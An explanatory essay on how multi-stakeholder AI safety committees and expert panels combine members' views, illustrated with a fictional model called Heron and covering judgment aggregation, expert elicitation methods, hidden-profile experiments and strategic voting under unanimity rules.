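# How multi-stakeholder committees on AI safety reach their advice, and what chairs and staff change

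## What are these committees, and when is their advice a compromise rather than an analysis?

An advisory committee on AI safety is a group that a government or an international organisation asks to assess the risks of artificial intelligence, or to recommend what to do about them. It cannot make law, so its influence depends on whether officials and legislators use the text it produces, usually a report or a set of guidelines. Sometimes they do. For example, the European Commission credits a group of experts it appointed in 2018 with the seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" that later guided its legislative work.

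Two kinds of committee give advice on AI safety. A multi-stakeholder committee has members from groups with different interests in the outcome, such as companies, campaign groups, universities and governments. An expert panel has members chosen for their knowledge, who speak for themselves even if governments nominated them. Members of both kinds will disagree about a good deal, but the committee normally has to publish a single text. How it combines their opinions determines whether readers get an assessment of the risk or a record of what the members could agree to print.

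### From mandate to publication

Founding documents and rules of procedure show who was allowed to change a committee's text at each stage. It is harder to establish who actually changed it, and most of the evidence comes from former members and outside critics.

The sponsor writes the mandate, which can determine part of the content before drafting begins. In the resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states confined the panel to non-military matters and to summaries that do not prescribe policy. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military-related malicious uses of chemical and biological technology.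 The mandate required these omissions whether or not any panel member objected to the topics.

Sponsors usually control appointments too. The European Commission planned up to 30 seats for its High-Level Expert Group on AI (*Call for applications for the selection of members*) but appointed 52 people from nearly 500 applicants (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). For the UN panel, the Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 (United Nations, *FAQ*).

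Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else reacts to their text. The Commission supplied its group's secretariat (the permanent or seconded staff who organise the work and sometimes draft) and expected members to act as rapporteurs, who write up a topic for the rest. The UN panel had three drafting and editing staff from the United Nations University, who answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. A third model separates the writers from the committee. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit in the UK commissioned a survey of the science that became the International AI Safety Report. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition, under which the chair appoints a writing group.

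Review brings in people who did not write the draft. For the International AI Safety Report, an advisory panel of government nominees comments, and the secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. This takes judgment, because someone has to turn several conflicting comments on a paragraph into one revised paragraph. The Commission sought comments on its group's draft ethics guidelines through an online forum that anyone could join. The UN panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

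Someone then has to declare the text finished. Many committees aim for consensus, meaning that no member maintains an objection. Unanimity is stricter because every member must explicitly agree. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016), which governs all its expert groups, members adopt reports by consensus in principle and by simple majority if they vote. Members who vote against or abstain may annex their reasons. Such an annex is a dissent note, as is a footnote or appendix that records a member's disagreement. For the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, the chair (the person who runs the committee and may also hold authority over its text) made the final decision on the wording.

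The General Assembly set no such rule for the UN panel. Its members describe their report as "a broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University criticise this and ask the panel to publish what threshold counts as consensus and how it decides when members disagree. Virginia Dignum sat on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel, so she is not writing as an opponent of the idea.

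The sponsor may still have a say after the committee has finished. Tucker and colleagues point out that governments approve the policymakers' summary of the UN's climate reports line by line. But the United Nations says it neither reviews nor approves the AI panel's findings. The Commission kept its freedom by telling applicants in advance that the group's work would not bind it.

### Representatives and experts in the same room

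Real committees mix the two sorts of member, and the Commission's rules make this explicit. Some members sit in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. Others represent either a single organisation or an interest that several organisations share. Only members sitting in a personal capacity must declare their interests, since the others represent theirs openly. If officials find that an applicant for an independent seat has a conflict of interest, they may instead appoint that person to represent a shared interest. The person would bring the same knowledge to the committee but have different duties.

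The resulting group was broad. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and the European consumer organisation BEUC among those represented. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign organisation that studies automated decision-making, held an institutional seat.

The UN panel is much closer to a pure expert panel. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the General Assembly required geographical and gender balance, allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. These rules about representation don't necessarily lower the quality of the science, but they do mean the selectors weighed more than expertise.

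Experts write the International AI Safety Report, and a separate panel of government nominees advises on it. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), has over 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies).

The US National Security Commission on AI fits neither description well. Congress created it as an advisory body in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its 15 commissioners included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as well as former officials and researchers, but nobody from a campaign group.

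| Body | Founder and dates | Size | Who nominates or appoints | Who drafts | How the text is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Commission; June 2018 to July 2020 | 52 members | Open call; the Commission's digital department appoints | Members, with a Commission secretariat | Consensus, or failing that a simple majority; dissenters may annex reasons |
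| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit; latest edition February 2026 | Over 100 contributors and 32 nominating governments and bodies (2026) | Chair appoints writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Writing group | Chair decides, under the first edition's rules |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly; created August 2025, members appointed February 2026 for three years | 40 members | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints | Members, with drafting staff | "Broad consensus"; no rule in the founding resolution |
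| US National Security Commission on AI | US Congress; 2018 to 2021 | 15 commissioners | Leaders of congressional committees (12), Secretary of Defense (2), Secretary of Commerce (1) | Commissioners and professional staff | Vote of the commissioners |

### Three ways to write one passage

It is easier to tell whether a committee's advice is a compromise or an analysis from the text than from the membership, because a committee full of lobbyists could in principle write a good analysis and a panel of professors can negotiate a compromise.

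Suppose a committee has to advise on a fictional model called Heron. Its developer wants to publish the weights, the files of numbers that let anyone run their own copy, but Heron could help people break into computer systems. All the figures below are invented.

In a negotiated compromise, what the members will accept determines the content:

> Heron offers important benefits to researchers and may, in certain contexts, present security risks. Before release the developer should consider appropriate safeguards, in proportion to the risk and with due regard for innovation.

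A company's representative can accept the advice because it is worded with "consider" and "in proportion", and a campaigner got "security risks" and "safeguards" included. But a developer still can't tell from it whether to publish the model's weights.

An amalgamation of views adds up or averages the members' opinions without reconciling the reasoning behind them:

> Seven of the twelve members judge Heron's safeguards adequate and five do not. Estimates of the chance of a serious attack within a year range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, with a median of 4 per cent. On balance the committee supports release of the weights.

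This is more useful than the compromise, and it shows openly how far apart the members are. But a member at 0.1 per cent and a member at 30 per cent must disagree about some underlying question, perhaps what attackers can already do without Heron, and a reader cannot tell which question it is.

An integrated safety analysis goes from shared evidence through stated reasoning to conclusions that follow from it:

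> Testers got past Heron's safeguards in two days. With the safeguards off, Heron broke into 9 of 30 test systems, while the best model already open to the public broke into 2. The developer can repair safeguards on a model that it hosts, but not on copies that others have downloaded. We think a security risk this large and irreversible outweighs the benefit of open weights to researchers, so the developer should offer Heron only as a hosted service. This reason would no longer hold if public models reached a similar score.

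The analysis could still be wrong. For example, thirty test systems may be too few, or unlike the systems that real attackers face. But a critic can dispute the test, the comparison or the trade-off, and work out which conclusion would no longer hold as a result.

### A working test

A single report often contains all three kinds of writing, so the following three-question test works better on a passage than on a whole document.

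**Do the conclusions follow from the stated premises?** A premise is missing if a reader could accept every finding and reject the recommendation without contradiction. In the amalgamated passage on Heron, a reader could accept the vote count and the median and still oppose release, because nothing in the passage connects a 4 per cent chance of attack to a decision. This test hardly applies to the compromise, because it recommends almost nothing.

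**Were changes between drafts made because of evidence or because of an objection?** An objection may carry evidence, and a company that gets a finding removed by showing that the experiment does not replicate has improved the report. The test is whether the reason for the change would have counted no matter who raised it. Of the three questions, this is the hardest for outsiders to answer, because they need successive drafts and some record of the discussion. The Commission requires "meaningful and complete" minutes from its expert groups and publishes members' submissions, though it can withhold documents to protect, among other things, its own decision-making. Even so, outsiders depend heavily on a former member's account of why the "red lines" disappeared from the EU group's ethics guidelines. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel's meeting summaries and replies to expert feedback made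 public, which would let outsiders ask this question about its reports.

**Are conflicts between findings resolved, explained or left side by side?** The UN panel's preliminary report does more than one of these. It traces the divergence between forecasts of AI's effect on economy-wide productivity to different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks, so a reader knows what evidence would narrow it. The treatment of open-weight models is weaker. The panel describes their benefits for local adaptation and outside scrutiny, notes that nobody can withdraw a capable model once it is public, and calls for balancing open innovation against safety benchmarks, but it does not identify the capabilities or conditions that would tip the balance. The panel had only three months and its mandate forbade it to prescribe policy, but it could still have explained what the answer depends on.

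Tucker and colleagues find another such conflict. The panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies on evidence from developers for its claims about capabilities and does not explain how it corrects for that. Tucker and colleagues argue from the published text and have no inside knowledge of the drafting, so their criticism is relevant to the first and third questions but does not answer the second.

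A passage can do well on all three and still rest on poor data, because the test assesses only whether the reasoning is coherent.

### Facts, values and the case for compromise

Compromise is the right outcome for some disagreements, including one in the Heron analysis. Whether testers can get past the safeguards is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on what anyone on the committee wants. But whether the security risk outweighs the benefit to researchers is a question of value. Two members who agree on every test result could still disagree about it, because one cares more about preventing attacks and the other about keeping research open.

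Bargaining suits the disagreement about values better than the one about facts. If one member thinks Heron will break into 2 of 30 systems and another thinks 16, the fact that both can accept 9 is no reason to believe it. It is better to run the test or, failing that, to publish both estimates with the grounds for each. But no test will settle how much risk researchers' freedom is worth. The people who would bear the risk and the people who would lose the freedom both have a claim to be heard. Terms that both can live with are a reasonable way to respect those claims, and are also more likely to last. The best argument for having companies and campaigners on a committee is therefore that they know what the people they speak for would lose under a policy, which an expert panel may not.

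Sponsors roughly separate analysis from compromise in their mandates. The UK Government barred the International AI Safety Report from making policy recommendations and required it to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The European Commission asked its expert group for ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness and dignity, so much of the work was bound to involve compromise between values. It would be unfair to criticise that group simply for negotiating.

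The line between analysis and compromise is not perfectly sharp. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A committee that calls Heron "dangerous" after 30 tests has made such a decision. It can still report the 9 successes in 30 tests separately from the word "dangerous", so that a reader with a different tolerance for error can draw a different conclusion.

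Problems arise when members present disagreements about values as disagreements about facts. A member who says "the evidence is too speculative" may be judging the tests, or may mean that acting on them would be bad for the speaker's employer. If the committee responds by softening the finding, it has wrongly bargained over the evidence. It could have reported the 9 in 30 result unchanged and negotiated openly over how much risk to accept.

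## Why can reasonable opinions add up to an incoherent assessment?

A committee can publish an assessment that contradicts itself even if every member is honest, well informed and consistent. The problem comes from how groups combine opinions, so it would remain without lobbying, though lobbying makes it worse.

### Three members and a vote

Suppose three committee members have to judge Heron, the fictional model introduced above, before anyone has tested it. They agree that the risk is serious (R) exactly when Heron has a dangerous capability (P) and outsiders can bypass its safeguards (Q). Member 1 accepts P and Q, and therefore R. Member 2 accepts P but expects the safeguards to hold. Member 3 thinks the safeguards are weak but doubts that Heron can do much harm.

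| | P: dangerous capability | Q: outsiders can bypass safeguards | R: serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but those in the bottom row are not. If the committee voted on each statement and published the results, it would report that Heron has a dangerous capability, that outsiders can bypass its safeguards, and that the risk is not serious. This happens because Members 1 and 2 form the majority for P, Members 1 and 3 form the majority for Q, and only Member 1 belongs to both.

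Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can split on those two questions the same way the members split on Heron.

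In another, starker example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

Votes can conflict even when they are held months apart. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to lower taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A safety committee that votes on the chapters of its report at separate meetings could have the same problem.

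### Why a better voting rule does not help

A committee that replaces majority voting to avoid the dilemma must still give up at least one of six conditions, because List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet them all. Universal domain, anonymity and systematicity apply to the rule itself, while completeness, consistency and deductive closure apply to the set of judgments it produces.

| Condition | What it requires | How a committee could give it up |
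|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of views that consistent members could hold | Members talk until their views converge |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap views with one another | One person has the last word |
| Systematicity | The same rule settles every statement, using only members' votes on that statement | Members vote on some statements and derive the others |
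| Completeness | The committee accepts either each statement or its denial | The committee stays silent unless support is very broad |
| Consistency | The committee never accepts both a statement and its denial | List and Pettit see no attractive way |
| Deductive closure | The committee accepts whatever follows from statements it has accepted | List and Pettit see no attractive way |

The Heron votes show why. P has two supporters, and so do Q and the denial of R. A rule that ignores who the supporters are and treats every statement alike must therefore accept all three or none of them. If the committee accepts all three, its acceptance of P and Q requires it to accept R as well as the denial of R. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept R, because it has not accepted the denial. But R implies P, which the committee has not accepted. The argument does not depend on majority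 voting, so a two-thirds rule fails too. List and Pettit's full proof covers any group of two or more people that judges two separate statements and the statement that both are true.

The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some pattern of opinions. It doesn't show how often these patterns occur in real committees, and List and Pettit offer no data on that.

Some disagreements don't make a committee's assessment incoherent. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Majority voting then reproduces the views of the middle member, which are consistent. Members could line up like this if they differed only in how alarmed they were about AI in general. Members 2 and 3 can't be lined up this way because they doubt different things. A committee that recruits people with different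 expertise is probably more likely to have members who doubt different things.

Requiring consensus avoids contradiction but leaves some questions unanswered. If the three members printed only what all of them accept, they could say that the risk is serious if P and Q both hold, which they knew before they started. A lower threshold can also keep the text consistent, but it has to rise with the number of questions. Three questions require more than two thirds of the members, or at least nine out of twelve, and ten questions require more than nine tenths.

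### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

Committees that want a verdict usually have to choose which votes to count. If the members vote only on the conclusion, they find that Heron poses no serious risk. This reflects the majority view on the sponsor's question, but the report can't give a reason that most members support. Member 2 supports the verdict because of doubts about Q and Member 3 because of doubts about P, yet a majority accepts each claim. The developer can't learn from the report whether to strengthen the safeguards. If testers later get past them, Member 2 will change sides and so will the majority, and readers will have had no warning that the verdict depended on the safeguards holding.

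If the members instead vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from those votes, they find that Heron does pose a serious risk. The report's reasons now support its verdict, and a critic can challenge them one at a time. But two of the three members think the verdict is wrong. In a case like the workers' vote, nobody on the committee would believe the conclusion it published.

Suppose that each of the three members judges each premise correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If Heron has the capability and its safeguards are weak, the committee detects the danger about 61 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises, and about 49 per cent when it votes on the conclusion. If Heron has the capability but its safeguards are sound, the committee raises a false alarm about 17 per cent of the time when it votes on the premises, and about 11 per cent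 when it votes on the conclusion. The better method therefore depends partly on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Real members read many of the same reports and so make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow these gaps.

Voting on premises also gives power to whoever picks them. As List and Pettit point out, no statement is inherently a premise, and people who share a set of questions may disagree about which to settle first. Suppose rewording a request and retraining the model are the two possible ways to get around Heron's safeguards. Member 1 thinks only rewording would work, Member 3 thinks only retraining would, and Member 2 thinks neither would. If the secretariat asks whether outsiders can bypass the safeguards, the members vote yes by two to one, and the committee declares a serious risk. If it asks about rewording and retraining separately, the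 members vote no on each by two to one, and the committee has to conclude that the safeguards will hold and that the risk is not serious.

No member changed their mind between these two versions, so the person who wrote the questions decided the outcome, perhaps without noticing. A member who cares mainly about the verdict also has a reason to misreport their view on a premise.

### The same fault in averaged probabilities

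List and Pettit's theorem is about yes-or-no judgments. Probabilities let members express how sure they are, but a similar fault appears when someone averages members' probabilities for each part of a risk separately.

Suppose one member of a two-person committee gives P a probability of 0.9 and Q a probability of 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Both treat P and Q as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change their estimate of the other. Each therefore multiplies the two numbers and puts the joint risk at 0.09. If the secretariat averages the members' estimates for P and Q separately, it gets 0.5 for each, then multiplies them to get a joint risk of 0.25, almost three times the figure that both members gave.

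The gap has a precise size:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether members who give a high estimate for P also tend to give a high one for Q. Here they do the opposite, so it is negative (0.09 = 0.25 − 0.16). The secretariat's method can also err in the other direction. If one member had given 0.9 for both parts and the other 0.1 for both, their joint estimates would be 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41, but the method would still produce 0.25.

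For the original pair, 0.09 is the right answer if one of the two members is right about both subjects. But perhaps the first member knows more about capabilities and the second knows more about safeguards, in which case the joint risk is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If each is right only about the other's subject, it is 0.01. Someone who thought all four combinations equally likely would average 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and get 0.25. Either 0.09 or 0.25 could be defended, but each depends on a view about who knows what, and a committee can average its members' estimates without forming one.

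Publishing the average for every quantity, including the joint risk, makes the numbers consistent, but they then imply that P and Q are connected, which neither member believes. A reader who sees 0.5 for P and 0.09 for the joint risk can work out that, if Heron has the capability, the chance that outsiders can bypass its safeguards is only 0.18, well below the published average of 0.5 for Q.

### What structured elicitation repairs

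Researchers who need estimates from a group often use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments. The oldest well-known version is the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of experts, traces its principles to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. After a set number of rounds, the organisers report the final distribution, often with its median or mean.

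The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) adds a discussion. Experts research the question and make a private estimate, discuss the results as a group, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second set. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. Unlike members of an ordinary committee, the experts don't have to agree.

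Roger Cooke's performance weights, which date from 1991, address a different problem, which is that some experts estimate better than others. The organisers first ask the experts test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5 per cent of the time. Over 20 questions, that means about one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least as far from this pattern by chance.

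An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score how narrow the ranges are. They multiply the two scores to get a weight, drop experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and take a weighted average of the remaining experts' answers to the real questions. This is hard to do for AI risk because good test questions need known answers and should resemble the real ones, and there is still little data on harms traceable to AI.

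Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a senior colleague, repeated rounds let experts who misread a question correct themselves, and Cooke's weights reduce the influence of people who are confidently wrong. But all three mainly improve the answer to one question at a time. If the first of the two Heron members earned three quarters of the weight, the averages would be 0.7 for P and 0.3 for Q. Multiplying them would give 0.21, although both members still say 0.09. Only giving one member all the weight would remove the gap.

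### Two recent elicitations on AI risk

The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. Between rounds, the researchers showed everyone the distribution of answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

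On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organisations took no extra measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" mitigations, both estimates fell to about 12 per cent, and all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more. These figures are averages of subjective beliefs. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

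A government cannot work out from these numbers how likely an AI catastrophe is overall. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

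The mitigation figures have a related weakness. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" measures short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If so, the 12 per cent is an average of answers to different questions. The study carefully combines expert views, and the researchers don't claim it does more than that. Experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design research together, might resolve disagreements that the Delphi process could only reveal.

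A smaller project, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), tried to connect the parts by starting with a specific scenario. For cyberattacks, it breaks down the yearly damage into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It then breaks down the chance of success by the steps of an attack. Experts estimate these quantities only after the researchers have laid out how they fit together.

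*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a ransomware attack on a small business. Nine cybersecurity experts took part, out of 43 approached. They estimated how the attack would change if criminals had increasingly capable AI systems, using the IDEA protocol with an online workshop between the two rounds. For each step of the attack, they gave the chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded. This avoids treating the steps as independent when they are not.

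The researchers also avoided the 0.25 problem by running many computer simulations of the attack and drawing all the estimates for each one from a single expert chosen at random. With the two Heron members, this method would give an average joint risk of 0.09. It keeps each expert's reasoning intact, but it cannot combine one expert's better knowledge of capabilities with another's better knowledge of safeguards.

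The results are still rough. Experts varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI system was. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but readers do get a diagram they can use to find the step that causes a disagreement.

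### A shared model and someone responsible for it

The ransomware study suggests that an integrated safety analysis first needs a shared model of the risk. This is a written account of the events that have to happen, what each term means, how the events depend on one another and how to combine the estimates. For Heron, members would assume that it has the capability, then estimate the chance that outsiders can bypass the safeguards for the particular use that makes the capability dangerous, instead of estimating that chance in isolation. Members who disagreed about the total risk could then check whether they disagreed about an individual event or about how the events are connected.

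Murray and colleagues warn in their methodology that experts who estimate narrow components may each picture a different mechanism, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could really happen. A fine breakdown can also leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate. The researchers therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than estimating the step as a whole.

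A shared model doesn't remove the need for judgment, because members can disagree about the model. One member might argue that the risk from Heron is serious only if attackers couldn't do the same damage without it, which adds a third condition. If the committee votes on each part of the model separately, the discursive dilemma can recur in the choice of model. Anonymity doesn't solve this problem in Delphi studies either. Their organisers choose the categories and write the questions, which gives them much of the power that the secretariat had over the vote on Heron's safeguards.

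Somebody therefore has to be responsible for keeping the committee's statements consistent. List and Pettit's version gives up anonymity, because one person's judgment counts for more than the others'. But that power can be limited to cases where the committee's accepted statements conflict, and members can be given a right of appeal. In practice the job may fall to staff, who see every draft. Whoever does it should take the contradiction back to the members, ask what evidence would change their minds about each premise, and record why one statement was dropped. Without that record, members can't tell whether the person resolved the conflict on the evidence or dropped whichever premise contradicted a conclusion they already preferred.

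## Why do members hold back or blur what they know?

The person who keeps a committee's statements consistent can only work with what the members have told one another. Members often leave out things that would have changed the conclusion. This can be unintentional, but members also sometimes keep quiet or exaggerate to influence the committee's decision or how others see them. The evidence comes mostly from small-group experiments and mathematical models, so it is better at showing how committees could go wrong than how often they do.

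### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three members are assessing Heron. All of them have read the same four reassuring findings, and each has also read two worrying findings that the others haven't seen. If every finding deserves equal weight, each member weighs four against two and arrives at the meeting thinking that Heron is probably safe. But together they have four reassuring findings and six worrying ones. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because only someone with all the facts can see which answer they support.

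The members could solve the problem by telling one another everything they know, but a finding all three know is more likely to come up because any of them can mention it. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any finding they know, a shared finding comes up about 66 per cent of the time and an unshared one only 30 per cent. On average, the group will then hear 2.6 of the four reassuring findings, which all three members know, and 1.8 of the six worrying ones, which are each known to only one member. The discussion will sound reassuring even though nobody intended it to. In a committee of twelve, a finding that everybody knows would come up about 99 per cent of the time, while a finding known to one person would still come up only 30 per cent of the time.

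In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed this explanation and a second bias, a tendency to remember and put forward facts that support the option one already prefers. They tested both ideas on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of the other two had four good and four bad.

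In 18 of the groups, every student read all the information, and 83 per cent of those groups chose A. In the rest, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two students in a group had the same pair. Each group could still have pieced together the full description, and the researchers had warned the students that others in their group might have different information. Of these groups, 38 reached a decision, and only 18 per cent of those chose A.

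Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. Where the facts that students received favoured candidate B, 61 per cent of them preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better if their members started out split between B and C, because arguing might bring out more facts, but these groups did no better. Later experiments on dissent have tested the idea more fully. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information included at least two students who had preferred him from the start.

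Many researchers have repeated the experiment with other tasks. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups also mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones. The gap was about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts tended to decide better. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on what they all already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

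Sharing the facts may not be enough for a committee to reach good advice. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* that a group has to reduce bias both in what it discusses and in how its members process what they hear. A member who already thinks Heron is safe may notice flaws in a worrying finding that they would have overlooked in a reassuring one.

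### Voting against your own evidence

A voting rule can also give members a reason to hide what they know, even if they all want the same outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this for juries that must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose three members must all vote "unsafe" before the committee can declare Heron unsafe. At first, they think Heron is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each then runs a private test that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and each wants to declare Heron unsafe if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be unsafe. One member's test result is "safe". This member's vote affects the outcome only if both of the others vote "unsafe", so the member should consider only that case.

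If the others vote according to their tests, that case has two "unsafe" results and one "safe" result. The chance of these results is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if Heron is unsafe, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it is safe. The first is four times the second, so the chance that Heron is unsafe is 0.8. The member therefore votes "unsafe", despite their own test result of "safe".

If everyone always reasoned like this, all the votes would be "unsafe" and would carry no information, so a member with a "safe" result would have no reason to defer to them. In the model, members with an "unsafe" result always vote "unsafe", and members with a "safe" result vote "unsafe" just often enough that none of them would gain by voting differently. They do this 29 per cent of the time in a committee of three and 81 per cent of the time in a committee of twelve. The problem disappears if a committee of three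 decides by simple majority, because a member's vote then matters only when the other two disagree. Those two votes cancel out, and the member can rely on their own test.

| Members and rule | Chance of declaring a safe system unsafe | Chance of missing an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| 3, majority, members follow their tests | 10% | 10% |
| 3, unanimity, members follow their tests | 1% | 49% |
| 3, unanimity, members vote strategically | 8% | 37% |
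| 12, unanimity, members follow their tests | Almost 0% | 93% |
| 12, unanimity, members vote strategically | 14% | 37% |

Strategic voting removes much of the protection against false alarms that people usually cite in defence of unanimity. That protection would be strong if members followed their tests, but when they vote strategically, a larger committee in this example raises more false alarms than a smaller one. Even after twelve "unsafe" votes, the chance that Heron is unsafe would be only about 82 per cent, because most members whose tests indicated "safe" would have voted "unsafe" anyway. A reader would mistake the unanimous vote for overwhelming evidence.

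Some people do vote like this in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each a private clue. Under unanimity, a large fraction of those whose clue pointed to innocence voted for the equivalent of conviction, roughly as the model predicts. The model predicted the groups' decisions less well.

### When talking first restores honesty

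Unlike real juries and committees, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's members don't talk before they decide. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a straw poll, a vote that doesn't count, before the real one. If the Heron members report their tests honestly in the straw poll, each of them then knows all three results and doesn't have to guess what the other votes mean. They can all vote for whichever conclusion the results support, so requiring unanimity does no harm.

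Members who would act at different levels of risk may still report their results honestly. With three tests, the pooled chance that Heron is unsafe is about 98 per cent if all three results are "unsafe", 80 per cent if two are, 20 per cent if one is and 2 per cent if none is. A member who would act at 30 per cent and another who would act at 70 per cent therefore want the same decision in every case, so neither can gain by misleading the other.

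Suppose a campaigner who would act at 10 per cent replaces one of them, while the other two still require 50. If only one test comes back "unsafe", the chance that Heron is unsafe is 20 per cent, so the campaigner wants to declare it unsafe and the others don't. If that one result is another member's, the campaigner can get the decision they want by also reporting "unsafe" in the straw poll. The others would then count two "unsafe" results, conclude that the chance is 80 per cent, and vote to declare Heron unsafe. Once they realise that the campaigner has a reason to misreport, they will stop believing the campaigner, even when the campaigner's test really did come back "unsafe".

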